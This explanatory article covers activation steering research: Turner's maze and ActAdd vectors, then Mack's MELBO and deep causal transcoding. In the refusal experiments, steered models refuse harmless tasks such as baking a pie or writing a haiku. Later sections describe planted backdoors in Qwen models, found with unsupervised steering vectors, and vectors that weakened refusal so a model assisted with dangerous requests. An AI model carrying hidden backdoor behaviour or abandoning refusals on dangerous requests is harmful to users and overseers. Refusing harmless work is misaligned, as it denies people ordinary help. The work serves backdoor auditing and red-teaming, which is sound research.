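# Andrew Mack's MELBO and Alex Turner's activation steering research

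## What is activation steering, and how did Turner's group come to it?

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", is the problem of bringing out unanticipated behaviors in a language model by changing its internals instead of its prompt. Andrew Mack posed the problem and offered a method for it in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 research post written under Alex Turner's mentorship. The method adds vectors to the numbers inside a running model. Turner's group had been doing that since early 2023, but always with a particular behavior in mind, and Mack set out to remove that restriction.

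### Activations, layers and steering vectors

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using the network's weights, and passes another list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, which depend on the input. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

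Language models such as GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2-XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

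Activation steering changes a trained model's behavior by adding a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to its activations partway through the forward pass. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activations. People usually change a model's behavior by rewriting the prompt or retraining the weights, but steering changes neither. It's a little odd that this ever works, since neural networks aren't trained to handle it, and adding values to the intermediate memory of an ordinary program would mostly produce garbage.

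### The cheese vector

The first network that Turner's group steered this way was a maze solver, not a language model. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, each with a different rule for where the cheese could be. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mostly studied the one trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, this network sometimes sends the mouse to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where those two routes split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances (from the cheese to the corner, and from the split to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Mini and colleagues took this as evidence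 that the network has more than one goal, and that features of the maze determine which one it acts on.

The network takes a picture of the maze as input, and about halfway through its layers it produces 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. To make the "cheese vector", the team ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square and recorded those activations. They then erased the cheese from the picture, ran the network again, and subtracted the new activations from the original ones. Turner gives the example of a toy network with two activations, where (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without gives a cheese vector of (1, 1). The team then subtracted this vector from the activations at the same layer, whichever square the mouse was on.

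At the starting square the result is trivial, because subtracting "cheese minus no cheese" from "cheese" leaves "no cheese". At other squares, the mouse's position changes the activations, so the terms no longer cancel, and the team had no guarantee that a vector from one square would have a sensible effect at another.

But when the team measured the effect at the fork in 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of the move toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. In many mazes the mouse behaved just as if the cheese were missing.

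The limits that Mini and colleagues report suggest that the vector has a narrower effect than the general control over cheese-seeking its name implies. Adding the vector, instead of subtracting it, did not make the mouse seek cheese more strongly. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. Both findings fit the team's favored explanation, that subtracting the vector blocks the network's detection of cheese at one spot. That explanation is only approximate, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different routes.

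The team also picked out by eye 11 of the same layer's 128 grids whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. Setting a single number in one of these grids to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the part of the maze matching that number's position. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team didn't find.

### The top-right vector

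By this time Turner was considering a much bigger claim, the "algebraic value editing conjecture", that one can change deep properties of a model, such as how nice it is, by running it on two inputs that differ in that property and adding the difference in activations to later runs. Turner recounts that a skeptical teammate asked why, if this was true, the team had found only one such vector for the maze. Turner had already failed to find a second in January, and agreed that another day without one would count against the idea. After five minutes' thought Turner had a candidate and gave it a 30% chance of working. It worked on the first try.

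The candidate came from Peli Grietzer's observation that the closer a maze's highest reachable square lies to the true top-right corner, the more strongly the mouse goes that way. Turner therefore edited a maze to open a corridor into the corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. With the resulting vector added, the mouse went all the way to the corner, whereas in unsteered runs it often stopped at a dead end short of it.

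Turner also varied the vector's strength. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one, while adding twenty times the vector made the mouse's moves nonsensical. In small mazes, the vector often had no effect. It transferred between mazes better than the cheese vector did, with some strange exceptions. For example, a vector taken from a small maze led the mouse competently to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the vector had basically no effect, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

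A commenter on Turner's post proposed that the vector changes what the network perceives, not what it values. The two mazes used to compute the vector differ in whether a path to the corner exists, so adding the vector may make the network compute its moves as though there were one. This would also explain the failures in both directions, since signaling cheese to a network that has already detected it would have little effect, as would removing a path that the maze doesn't have. Mini and colleagues prefer to say that the network tracks a "priority" for the corner and that the vector raises it. The maze experiments don't settle which description is right, and the answer matters for the conjecture, which was about editing values.

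The two vectors also worked together, though Mini and colleagues had thought the edits might interfere with each other. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse passed the cheese and headed for the corner. This is a fairly easy test, since a mouse that ignores the cheese tends to go toward the top right anyway, and the evidence consists of example mazes.

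The method worked on more than one network, which is a better reason to take it seriously. Turner tried the cheese vector on Langosco's 14 other networks, after predicting with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven. It worked on essentially every network that ever takes a detour to reach cheese, though the evidence was ambiguous for one that rarely does. Turner's stated probability that the same technique would work on language models fell from 60% to 35%, then rose to 65% by March 2023.

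### Activation addition, step by step

The group was already trying the technique on GPT-2-XL. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) named it activation addition, or ActAdd. To explain it, they steer the prompt "I love dogs" toward weddings, using a simplified model in which each residual stream holds one number instead of 1,600.

1. Run the model on the extra prompt " wedding". (The space belongs there, because GPT-2's tokens for words inside a sentence include the space before them.) The model puts a start-of-text marker in front, so there are two token positions.
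2. Store the activations just before a chosen layer, say layer 6. In the example they are −10 for the marker and 36 for " wedding".
3. Multiply them by a coefficient, which sets the strength. Here it is 1.
4. Run the model on "I love dogs" and stop just before layer 6. With the marker there are four positions, holding −10, 20, 35 and 5.
5. Add the stored numbers to the first two positions, which gives −20, 56, 35 and 5.
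6. Let the model finish the run from there and write its continuation.

The values at the positions for "love" and "dogs" don't change at layer 6, but the addition still affects those positions in later layers, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In this version, the "steering vector" is a short sequence of vectors, one for each token of the extra prompt.

A single prompt often isn't enough. Its activations carry the property of interest along with much else, such as the marker, and the word's position and grammar. ActAdd in its standard form therefore uses two contrastive prompts and subtracts one from the other, after padding them to the same length:

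$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Here $h$ is the activations of the user's prompt at the chosen layer, $h_+$ and $h_-$ are those of the two contrastive prompts, and $c$ is the coefficient. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out. With "Love" as the positive prompt and "Hate" as the negative one, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Without steering, it wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When steered with a pair of sentences placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France, the model wrote that people who wanted to see the tower flocked to the Vatican.

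### What the tests on language models found

Samples like these are easy to pick selectively. Turner and colleagues report that they chose the most striking of the first three completions for each vector, and included 11 of the 12 vectors they thought showed something distinct. Their measurements are stronger evidence. The main one uses perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity on wedding text should fall if steering makes GPT-2-XL more likely to write about weddings, and perplexity on other text should rise if steering damages the model.

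Turner's group subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for " weddings" and added the difference before layer 16. Perplexity fell to 0.875 of its normal value on wedding-related sentences and stayed nearly unchanged, at 0.994, on unrelated ones. For comparison, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence in the prompt. This lowered perplexity to 0.890 of normal on the wedding sentences but raised it to 1.132 on the others. A single added word is a poor prompt, so the comparison is little evidence of whether steering beats good prompting, but it does show that adding activations has a different effect from adding the word itself.

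In another experiment, the team built an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector from activations at the bottom of the network, where they represent little more than the words themselves, and added it at layer 20. The completions were barely angrier, whereas the ordinary vector, taken from layer 20 and added there, produced a stream of abuse. The layers in between must therefore contribute most of the vector's effect.

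The effect also depends on the layer where the vector is added. In a sweep across GPT-2-XL's layers, the wedding vector worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering was less effective on other topics. Single-word vectors for a range of subjects raised the share of on-topic completions by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", which showed no gain.

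A 2024 version of the paper added tests on two newer models, Meta's OPT and LLaMA-3. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the love-minus-hate vector lowered OPT's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, compared with 0.122 for the best rival method. LLaMA-3 was less toxic to begin with, and its score fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108.

The sentiment results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The task was to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. From negative to positive, ActAdd raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 0.417 to 0.669, which Turner and colleagues call state of the art. But the closest rival, PREADD-S, ran on OPT, and on that model it beat ActAdd by 0.624 to 0.564, though its text was far less fluent. From positive to negative, ActAdd on OPT reached 0.432, behind PREADD-S at 0.631 and another method, FUDGE, at 0.532. FUDGE's text was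 about as fluent as ActAdd's. The paper also uses the word "competitive", which seems about right.

To look for side effects, the team applied the wedding vector to GPT-2-XL and gave it nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank questions of general knowledge. The model answered about as accurately as it did without the vector. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one mild vector at one setting, and the team did not examine effects on reasoning.

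Several attempts failed outright:

- "Love" without "Hate" to balance it, added before layer 10, left the model as hateful as ever.
- A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 broke the grammar. Useful coefficients were typically below 15.
- The team tried to instill a rule, that a special shriek should follow every use of the word "goose", and got incoherent babble.
- About an hour's search for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French turned up nothing.

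The goose example is the most informative of these. A vector could push the model toward a subject or a mood, but the team couldn't get it to make the model follow a conditional instruction. The user also has to find a layer and coefficient that work, although Turner and colleagues report that good settings tend to carry over between uses.

Random vectors of about the same size as a working steering vector hardly changed what GPT-2-XL wrote. This result became important later, and *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* credits it to this work. Pushing the model's activations in most directions has little effect, and only a few directions change its behavior in a coherent way.

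### Earlier steering vectors, and what was new

Turner's group did not invent steering vectors, and took the term from earlier work. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether some vector could make a small version of GPT-2, with its weights frozen, produce any sentence they chose. They began with a random vector $z$ and improved it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks, until the model gave the target sentence $x$ the highest probability they could reach:

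$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

Here $x_t$ is the sentence's token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Adding the vector at layer 6 or 7 of the model's 12 gave a perfect or near-perfect match for sentences of up to 128 tokens. The method mostly failed near the first and last layers, and in the later ActAdd work, the middle layers also worked best.

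Subramani and colleagues also averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland". When they added it at sufficient strength, the model wrote that the desserts were very tasty. Steering by a difference therefore already existed in 2022, and Turner's group removed the optimization. Each of Subramani's vectors requires its own run of gradient descent, whereas ActAdd needs two forward passes and a subtraction. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper from outside the group, makes the same distinction, describing ActAdd as using natural-language prompts instead of gradients. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023 for making models more truthful.

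Because ActAdd requires no optimization, the group found most of its example pairs within minutes, and anyone able to run the model could try more. The lack of optimization also matters for understanding how models work. A long enough search might find an unusual vector that forces the desired output. ActAdd does no such search, so when "Love" minus "Hate" makes completions more loving, the more likely explanation is that the model already represents that contrast as a direction in its activations and uses it.

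To make any of these vectors, researchers had to know in advance what they were looking for. Subramani and colleagues needed the target sentence. The cheese vector required two pictures of a maze that differed only in the cheese, and the top-right vector came after Grietzer had noticed what drew the mouse to the corner. ActAdd requires two prompts that differ in the behavior of interest, and its successor, contrastive activation addition (CAA), requires many such pairs. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack groups the earlier methods as ways of steering toward behaviors already known. Someone who doesn't suspect that a model has a behavior can't write the prompts that would isolate it.

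## How does MELBO find steering vectors without contrastive prompts?

Mack developed MELBO under Turner's mentorship in the winter of 2024 at MATS, a program that pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors. The method drops ActAdd's contrastive prompts and returns to gradient-based optimization, which Turner and colleagues had not used. It optimizes a vector so that adding it at an early layer changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The researcher finds out what the vector makes the model do only afterwards, by generating text with the vector added and reading it.

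### Why look for unanticipated behaviors?

Mack observes that a language model often seems to have several modes of behavior, and that small changes of wording can switch between them. This makes it hard to test for a dangerous capability, because if the capability doesn't show up, the model may lack it or the tester may not have found the right prompt. A model could also contain a backdoor, planted by someone who tampered with its training data or, more speculatively, by a model that is deceiving its developers. Mack argues that most existing defenses assume the defender knows the bad behavior and only needs to train it away or find its trigger, but an attacker could pick a behavior that nobody has thought of.

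One could hunt for such behaviors by trying many prompts. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack gives three reasons to change the model's internals instead:

- **Generalization.** A vector can be added on other prompts, to see whether the same behavior returns. An odd prompt that produces an odd answer may be a one-off. In a reply to a commenter, Mack gives the example of subtle, deliberate coding errors, which nobody could recognize as a pattern from a single answer.
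- **Coverage.** Internal changes might reach behaviors that begin with words the model would almost never produce by itself.
- **Anomaly detection.** Auditors could collect many vectors before releasing a model, then watch for activations that resemble one of them while people are using it.

Mack calls these promises, not guarantees, and did not test the third. Strictly, MELBO is the name of the problem, and any method that changes a model's internals can be judged against these aims. A more modest use is to run a quick unsupervised search before writing contrastive prompts, since good sets take time to write and the search could show which behaviors a model can be steered toward.

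### The objective

Write $\Delta(\theta)$ for the change in the target layer's activations when the vector $\theta$ is added at the source layer. In its simplest form, MELBO solves

$$\max_{\|v\|=1} \|\Delta(Rv)\|^2$$

where $v$ is a direction and the radius $R$ is the length of the vector actually added. The length has to be fixed, because otherwise the optimizer could usually increase the change just by making the vector longer. Nothing in the formula refers to a behavior or to any output text. The model only has to process the prompt as far as the target layer.

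The full version allows for several prompts and many token positions:

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation vector for prompt $i$ at token position $t$ with $\theta$ added, $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the activation vector without $\theta$, and $I_i$ is the set of token positions included for that prompt. One prompt is often enough. MELBO adds the same vector at every position, as Mack confirmed to a reader, whereas ActAdd changes only as many positions as its contrastive prompts have tokens.

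The exponent $p$ controls how concentrated the change is across positions. With $p=2$, a change of length 2 at one position counts as much as changes of length 1 at four positions. With $p=4$, it counts as much as changes of length 1 at sixteen positions, so optimization favors large changes at a few positions. Mack found that with $p$ above 4, the vectors tended to do nothing or produce gibberish.

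The root $q$ mostly helps the search start. A random starting vector barely affects the target layer, and raising a tiny change to the fourth power leaves the objective almost flat. If the change has length 0.01, the slope of its fourth power is 0.000004. Setting $q=p$ takes the fourth root, which raises the slope to 1. With several prompts, the root also keeps one very sensitive prompt from dominating the sum.

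Mack's suggested defaults are layer 8 as the source, a target eight layers before the end, $R$ between 0.1 and 10, $p$ of 2 or 4, and $q$ of 1 or $p$. Mack describes these defaults as a subjective impression. The choice of layers follows the hypothesis that, in transformers, early layers compute meaningful building blocks, middle layers turn these into a plan, and the last layers pick the words. If so, adding a vector at an early layer, with its effect measured before the last layers, should alter the plan.

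The search starts from a random vector and uses gradient ascent with the AMSGrad optimizer. (The more common Adam sometimes oscillated at large $R$.) It takes 100 to 1,000 steps per vector and stops at a local peak, which may not be the highest one. Different starting points can lead to different peaks, which Mack uses to look for different behaviors. For more variety, he trains the vectors one at a time and can force each to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones.

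Orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect. In one experiment, Mack compared the target-layer changes that different vectors produced and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, whereas unrelated directions would score near 0. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner later found hundreds of orthogonal vectors that each make one small model write code (*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, 2024). Mack suggests penalizing similarity at the target layer, where it matters more.

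### Adapters

A steering vector is the same for every token, and some behaviors may need different pushes at different positions. Mack therefore also tried adapters, which change a weight matrix. Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP, which computes a list of hidden activations $h$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ before adding the result to the residual stream. The adapter replaces $W$ with

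$$W' = W + R\,\Omega_B\Omega_A^{\top}$$

where $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ each have $r$ columns of length 1. For each pair of columns, the adapter measures how far $h$ points along the column of $\Omega_A$ and adds that multiple of the matching column of $\Omega_B$. What it adds therefore depends on the token and the prompt. The objective is unchanged. The extra freedom has a cost, because Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters carried over to new prompts less coherently than vectors did.

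### A toy example

Here is an invented illustration of why the radius and the starting point matter so much. Suppose the source layer holds two numbers, and adding $(x, y)$ to them changes the target layer by

$$\Delta(x,y) = \big(0.1x,\; 5\max(0,\,y-1)\big)$$

The $x$ direction has a weak effect at any length, but the $y$ direction has no effect until $y$ passes 1, after which its effect is strong.

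At $R=0.5$, $y$ can't reach 1. The largest change is 0.05, at $(0.5, 0)$ or $(-0.5, 0)$, so a search at this radius would not detect that $y$ has any effect. At $R=2$, the best vector is $(0, 2)$, with a change of 5. The best vector switches abruptly from the $x$-axis to the $y$-axis at a radius of about 1.02.

Even at $R=2$, the search may fail. If it starts where $y$ is below 1, the only slope it can follow is along $x$, so it climbs to $(2, 0)$ or $(-2, 0)$ and stops with a change of 0.2. Two thirds of the circle of radius 2 lies below $y=1$, so most random starts miss the better answer. Orthogonality helps because once one search has ended on the $x$ axis, the next vector must be either $(0, 2)$ or the useless $(0, -2)$.

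The example also shows why one can't examine small pushes and scale up the best one, since only $x$ has any effect close to zero. Mack tried a similar shortcut on Qwen-1.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. He computed the directions in which the objective curves most steeply around zero, which are the top eigenvectors of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). These directions did nothing interesting at any length, and Mack concluded that the full search was needed.

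The toy example has no upper limit on $R$, but a real model does, because too large a value produces nonsense. In most of Mack's examples, an intermediate value gave text that was both fluent and different from the usual answer. That range can be narrow. *ARENA4.0 capstone hyperparameter tuning for MELBO*, a four-day student replication on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, placed the best value at about 0.7 to 0.75. The share of answers that another model judged comprehensible began to fall above 0.55, and past about 0.9 most answers were nonsense.

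Mack proposed finding the right radius by plotting the variety of the answers against $R$ and choosing the point where it starts to rise sharply. The students swept $R$ and found a peak in "diversity" near the value they preferred by eye. This is weak support for the proposal, because they plotted the average similarity between answers as "diversity", and similarity should fall as the answers become more varied.

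### Why would a large effect mean anything?

Mack did not know beforehand that this would work. Small vectors might have done nothing and large ones might have produced only gibberish, with no useful range between. There was less reason to expect meaningful vectors from MELBO than from ActAdd, whose vectors come from real prompts, because MELBO optimizes only for causing a large change.

Mack's explanation is that trained networks suppress most disturbances, a property called noise stability. Arora and colleagues found in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) that noise injected at one layer of an image classifier has very little effect on the higher layers. This can happen when a layer's matrix stretches a few directions strongly and the rest weakly. A signal along the strong directions passes through, while noise is spread evenly over all directions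 and mostly shrinks.

A random steering vector behaves like this noise. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, such as GPT-2-XL's residual stream, its component along any given direction is typically about one fortieth of its length. Even if the model uses a great many directions, a random vector is unlikely to line up well with any of them. If a vector causes a large change for its length, the later layers must respond to it, and Mack infers that the vector is "structurally important".

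If a vector has a large effect, later layers react to its direction, but ordinary prompts may never produce activations along it. One commenter on Mack's post objected that such vectors might reveal how a network can be made to work rather than how it normally works. Mack regards this partly as an advantage, because ordinary prompts leave backdoors inactive. MELBO's objective also gives some protection against vectors that merely force a desired output, because it doesn't specify a target output, so any coherent behavior that appears is a side effect.

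Mack's evidence on random vectors was informal. At the radius where trained vectors gave interesting answers, random ones typically rephrased the normal answer or changed nothing, and Mack published notebooks in which readers could check this. Mack also had the impression that random vectors have no useful radius, and said that the noise-stability hypothesis had not been tested extensively. Mack proposed, but didn't run, a test of whether MELBO works better on networks trained with more noise in their activations.

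Another commenter asked whether longer random vectors would have the same effect, which a comparison at equal length can't answer. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a later research post, compared MELBO and random vectors at several lengths on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding them at layer 7 of 28. In one task, a small square marked the correct options in the examples. The model had used this hint to answer a math question but usually didn't mention it when asked to explain its choice. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often. MELBO's did so more efficiently and at much smaller lengths, though the post describes their results as sometimes more erratic than those of random vectors eight times as long.

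The same author also tried a harmful question to check Mack's impression more directly, but called the result "not very conclusive" because the model often answered helpfully without any intervention. After this, I would not put much weight on Mack's stronger claim, since random vectors can bring out different behavior if they are long enough. The weaker claim, that a trained vector does far more than a random one of the same length, fits both sets of experiments and is enough for the argument from noise stability.

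### Deep causal transcoding

Later in 2024, Mack gave the method a more explicit theory, called deep causal transcoding (DCT). The original objective measures only the size of the change at the target layer, while DCT also models its direction.

The idea is easiest to see with refusals. Suppose an early layer writes "this request is harmful" into the residual stream along one direction. A later layer reads that direction and, if the signal is strong enough, writes "refuse" along another. Mack's hypothesis is that many behaviors depend on simple links of this kind, and that their effects persist through many layers while less important effects die out. One can then approximate a stretch of ten or more layers by a network with a single hidden layer:

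$$\Delta(Rw)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot w)\,u_j$$

Here $w$ is any direction of length 1 at the source layer, and $\Delta$ is now averaged over prompts and token positions. Each $v_j$ is an input direction that can serve as a steering vector, and $u_j$ is the output direction it produces at the target layer. The number $\alpha_j$ sets the strength of this effect, and the function $\sigma$ determines how the effect grows as $w$ aligns with $v_j$.

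Fitting this network to random pushes would be slow, since nearly all of them miss every $v_j$. Mack instead matches its derivatives at zero to those of the real model:

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\big\|R^kT^{(k)}-\hat{T}^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

$T^{(k)}$ contains the $k$-th derivatives of the real model, and $\hat{T}^{(k)}$ contains those of the small network. The factor $R^k$ gives higher derivatives more weight as the radius grows.

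Mack compares three choices of $\sigma$. A linear $\sigma$ uses only first derivatives, and the directions can be computed with a standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition. But this method is guaranteed to recover the true directions only if they are exactly orthogonal, which Mack considers unrealistic because models probably use more directions than their residual stream has dimensions. A quadratic $\sigma$ uses second derivatives and can recover directions that overlap somewhat, but it takes more compute. The exponential choice, $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$, uses derivatives of every order, since they all equal 1 at zero. There is no proof that it recovers the true directions, but it performed best in Mack's tests and became the recommended version.

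For the exponential version, minimizing $L$ amounts to maximizing

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,u_j\cdot\Delta(Rv_j)\;-\;\frac12\sum_{j,k}\alpha_j\alpha_k\,(u_j\cdot u_k)\big(e^{v_j\cdot v_k}-1\big)$$

The first sum rewards input directions that cause a large change along their output directions. The second penalizes pairs that duplicate each other. With a single pair, only the first sum affects the choice of directions. The best $u$ then points along the change, so $u\cdot\Delta(Rv)$ equals the length of the change. Maximizing that length over $v$ is the original MELBO objective. In DCT's terms, the older method therefore searches for one link at a time.

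The equivalence is exact only while $R$ is small enough for the derivatives at zero to describe the model. The toy example breaks it at $R=2$, since every derivative at zero misses what happens once $y$ passes 1. The training algorithm is less limited than the theory, because it measures effects at distance $R$ and not at zero. Mack calls it orthogonalized gradient iteration:

1. Choose initial input directions from a cheap approximation to the linear version.
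2. Make all the input directions orthogonal to one another.
3. Replace each $u_j$ with the change that $v_j$ now causes at the target layer, and each $v_j$ with the source-layer direction that would most increase the change along $u_j$.
4. Rescale everything to length 1, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, compute the strengths $\alpha_j$ by least squares.

Step 3 replaces $v_j$ with the rescaled gradient instead of taking a small step toward it. This leaves a solution unchanged, because the gradient there already points along $v_j$ and rescaling it gives the same vector. Since step 3 comes after step 2, the final directions don't have to be orthogonal, unlike in the original method.

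The algorithm trains all the vectors in parallel and usually converges in about ten rounds. Mack reports learning 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds, using a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. At that speed, generating text with the vectors takes longer than finding them, and Mack described generation as the new bottleneck.

DCT also comes with a procedure for choosing $R$. Mack draws random directions, predicts their effects from first derivatives alone, and measures how far the real effects depart from the prediction:

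$$E(R)=\sum_j\big\|\Delta(Rw_j)-R\,T^{(1)}w_j\big\|^2$$

The procedure then picks the $R$ at which $E(R)$ reaches a preset value $\lambda$. The reasoning is that a model's useful computations involve thresholds, like the one at $y=1$ in the toy example. Below the thresholds, effects are proportional to the push and the error is near zero. The error starts to grow when the push is large enough for the thresholds to matter.

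This replaces one setting with another, but $\lambda$ seems to need less adjustment. With source and target ten layers apart, Mack used $\lambda = 0.5$ for every exponential DCT, on models of different families and depths. The resulting $R$ still needed correcting by hand at least once, on a version of Mistral-7B trained with "circuit breaking", a method from Zou and colleagues (2024) that is meant to scramble a model's activations on harmful requests. The procedure gave an $R$ of 0.21, which was too weak to bring out anything meaningful, so Mack multiplied it by four before steering.

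## What has MELBO found in language models, and what has it missed?

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack tried the method on backdoors, arithmetic reasoning and refusals. The backdoor experiment is the most informative because Mack had planted the hidden behaviors and knew what the method should find.

### Planted backdoors

Mack fine-tuned (trained further) two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a base model that continues text and a chat model that answers users. He trained both on questions like "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?", and they learned to work out the two sums and then multiply them. They also learned to write that they loved cheese instead if the first sum was 0+0, and to write "I HATE YOU" over and over if it was 0+1.

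Mack then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model using one question, without either trigger or any example of either behavior. In the base model, three vectors brought out "I HATE YOU" and two brought out the cheese. In the chat model, two brought out "I HATE YOU" and one brought out the cheese.

An auditor would have had to spot five odd answers among 100 in the base model, or three in the chat model. Most other vectors gave noisy versions of the normal arithmetic, so the backdoors would probably have stood out. But a few other vectors also gave odd answers, mixing the sums with another subject such as a detective story, botany or street directions. One base-model vector repeatedly produced "I love this product!", which Mack suggests is the cheese backdoor partly surfacing, but nobody could have made that connection without already knowing about the cheese.

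The test was also easier than a real audit. The prompt came from the same narrow task as the backdoors, and Mack already knew what they were when he tuned the settings by hand. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't tell when the settings are good enough. Mack acknowledges that realistic use would need a more systematic search, with measures of how varied and fluent the answers are.

Mack never found a third, subtler backdoor, which made the model multiply instead of add when the first sum was 4+2. The model wrote 4+2=8 and also multiplied when computing b. Mack tried vectors and adapters on both models with various settings, but none produced this behavior, probably because MELBO looks for large changes. Switching from arithmetic to "I HATE YOU" changes almost everything about the text, while a wrong sum doesn't change its topic or format.

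This miss is serious because Mack considers such a backdoor closer to the ones people worry about most, such as one that slips a vulnerability into generated code.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Language models often solve problems better when they write out the steps. Mack asked whether MELBO could have revealed this to someone who didn't know it. He gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B one solved example that stated only the final number, followed by a new question. This primed the model to answer immediately, and it got 11% of such questions right.

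Of 32 vectors trained on that prompt, seven made the model write out its reasoning. One of them raised accuracy on new numbers to 63%. The behavior was a little messy. On the training question, the model first gave 80, the answer to the solved example, then worked its way to the correct answer, 99. On another question, it wrote the whole calculation on one line.

The jump from 11% to 63% partly reflects a prompt that discouraged the model from writing out its working. Still, the model must already have been able to do the arithmetic, because Mack's search used neither the correct answer nor an example of reasoning, and a fixed vector can't contain the products of numbers that weren't used to find it.

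The adapters did worse. Mack trained one on a version of the task without the solved example, and it made the model reason in Portuguese. The model still used Portuguese on new questions, but its reasoning did not generalize. In the four examples Mack prints, the model answered 17, −24, 12 and 10, where the correct answers were 100, 24, 60 and 110, and nearly every mistake was of a different kind.

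### Refusals and games

For the refusal experiment, Mack used a larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat, and trained 32 orthogonal vectors on one dangerous request that the model normally declines. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, so Mack concentrated on four that did more.

Two of these vectors weakened refusal. In long conversations, the steered model went along with further dangerous requests, but it kept drifting into role-play with one vector and into talk of simulations with the other. Mack had to remind it to stay in the real world. He also subtracted each vector, scaled to about ten times its normal length. With one subtracted, the model refused to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, saying this was dangerous. Subtracting the other worked less well, as the model answered the pie question in Chinese and declined the shoe question, claiming not to know how.

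The remaining two vectors made the model assume a game context. With one, it interpreted every ambiguous question Mack tried, including how to tame a cat, as being about the video game Minecraft. With the other, it answered as though in a tabletop role-playing game. When asked whether there was a diamond in the box, it said that there was and that it was worth 10 gold pieces.

These vectors do more than produce one odd answer, but they also impair the model somewhat. With the Minecraft vector, the model said that players tame wolves with fish. Without steering, it correctly said bones when Mack asked specifically about Minecraft.

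Mack discovered after the experiment that he had used a non-standard version of the chat format, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. He kept the results because the model behaved similarly in both formats, and ran a preliminary repeat with the correct one. Of the first four new vectors, one reproduced the Minecraft behavior and another weakened refusal. He didn't report repeating the tests of the tabletop vector or of subtraction. Throughout the experiment, he judged the results by reading conversations and didn't measure how often the model refused.

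*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, the student replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, offers some independent support. The students trained 128 vectors on the same request and found one that weakened refusal. Subtracting it made the model refuse to write a haiku about flowers, though subtraction didn't cause a refusal on every prompt. Even when the vector weakened refusal, the model often just listed implausible meanings of the request, such as cheating on a diet when asked for help with cheating on an exam.

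Other vectors switched the model into German, Chinese or Vietnamese, and two made it respond like a crisis line. With one of those two, the model answered a question about the nearest airport with a helpline number. The students suspect that Meta deliberately trained the model to respond this way, in which case the vectors triggered a real behavior in the wrong context. The students did not find a Minecraft vector, and they did not try the backdoor test.

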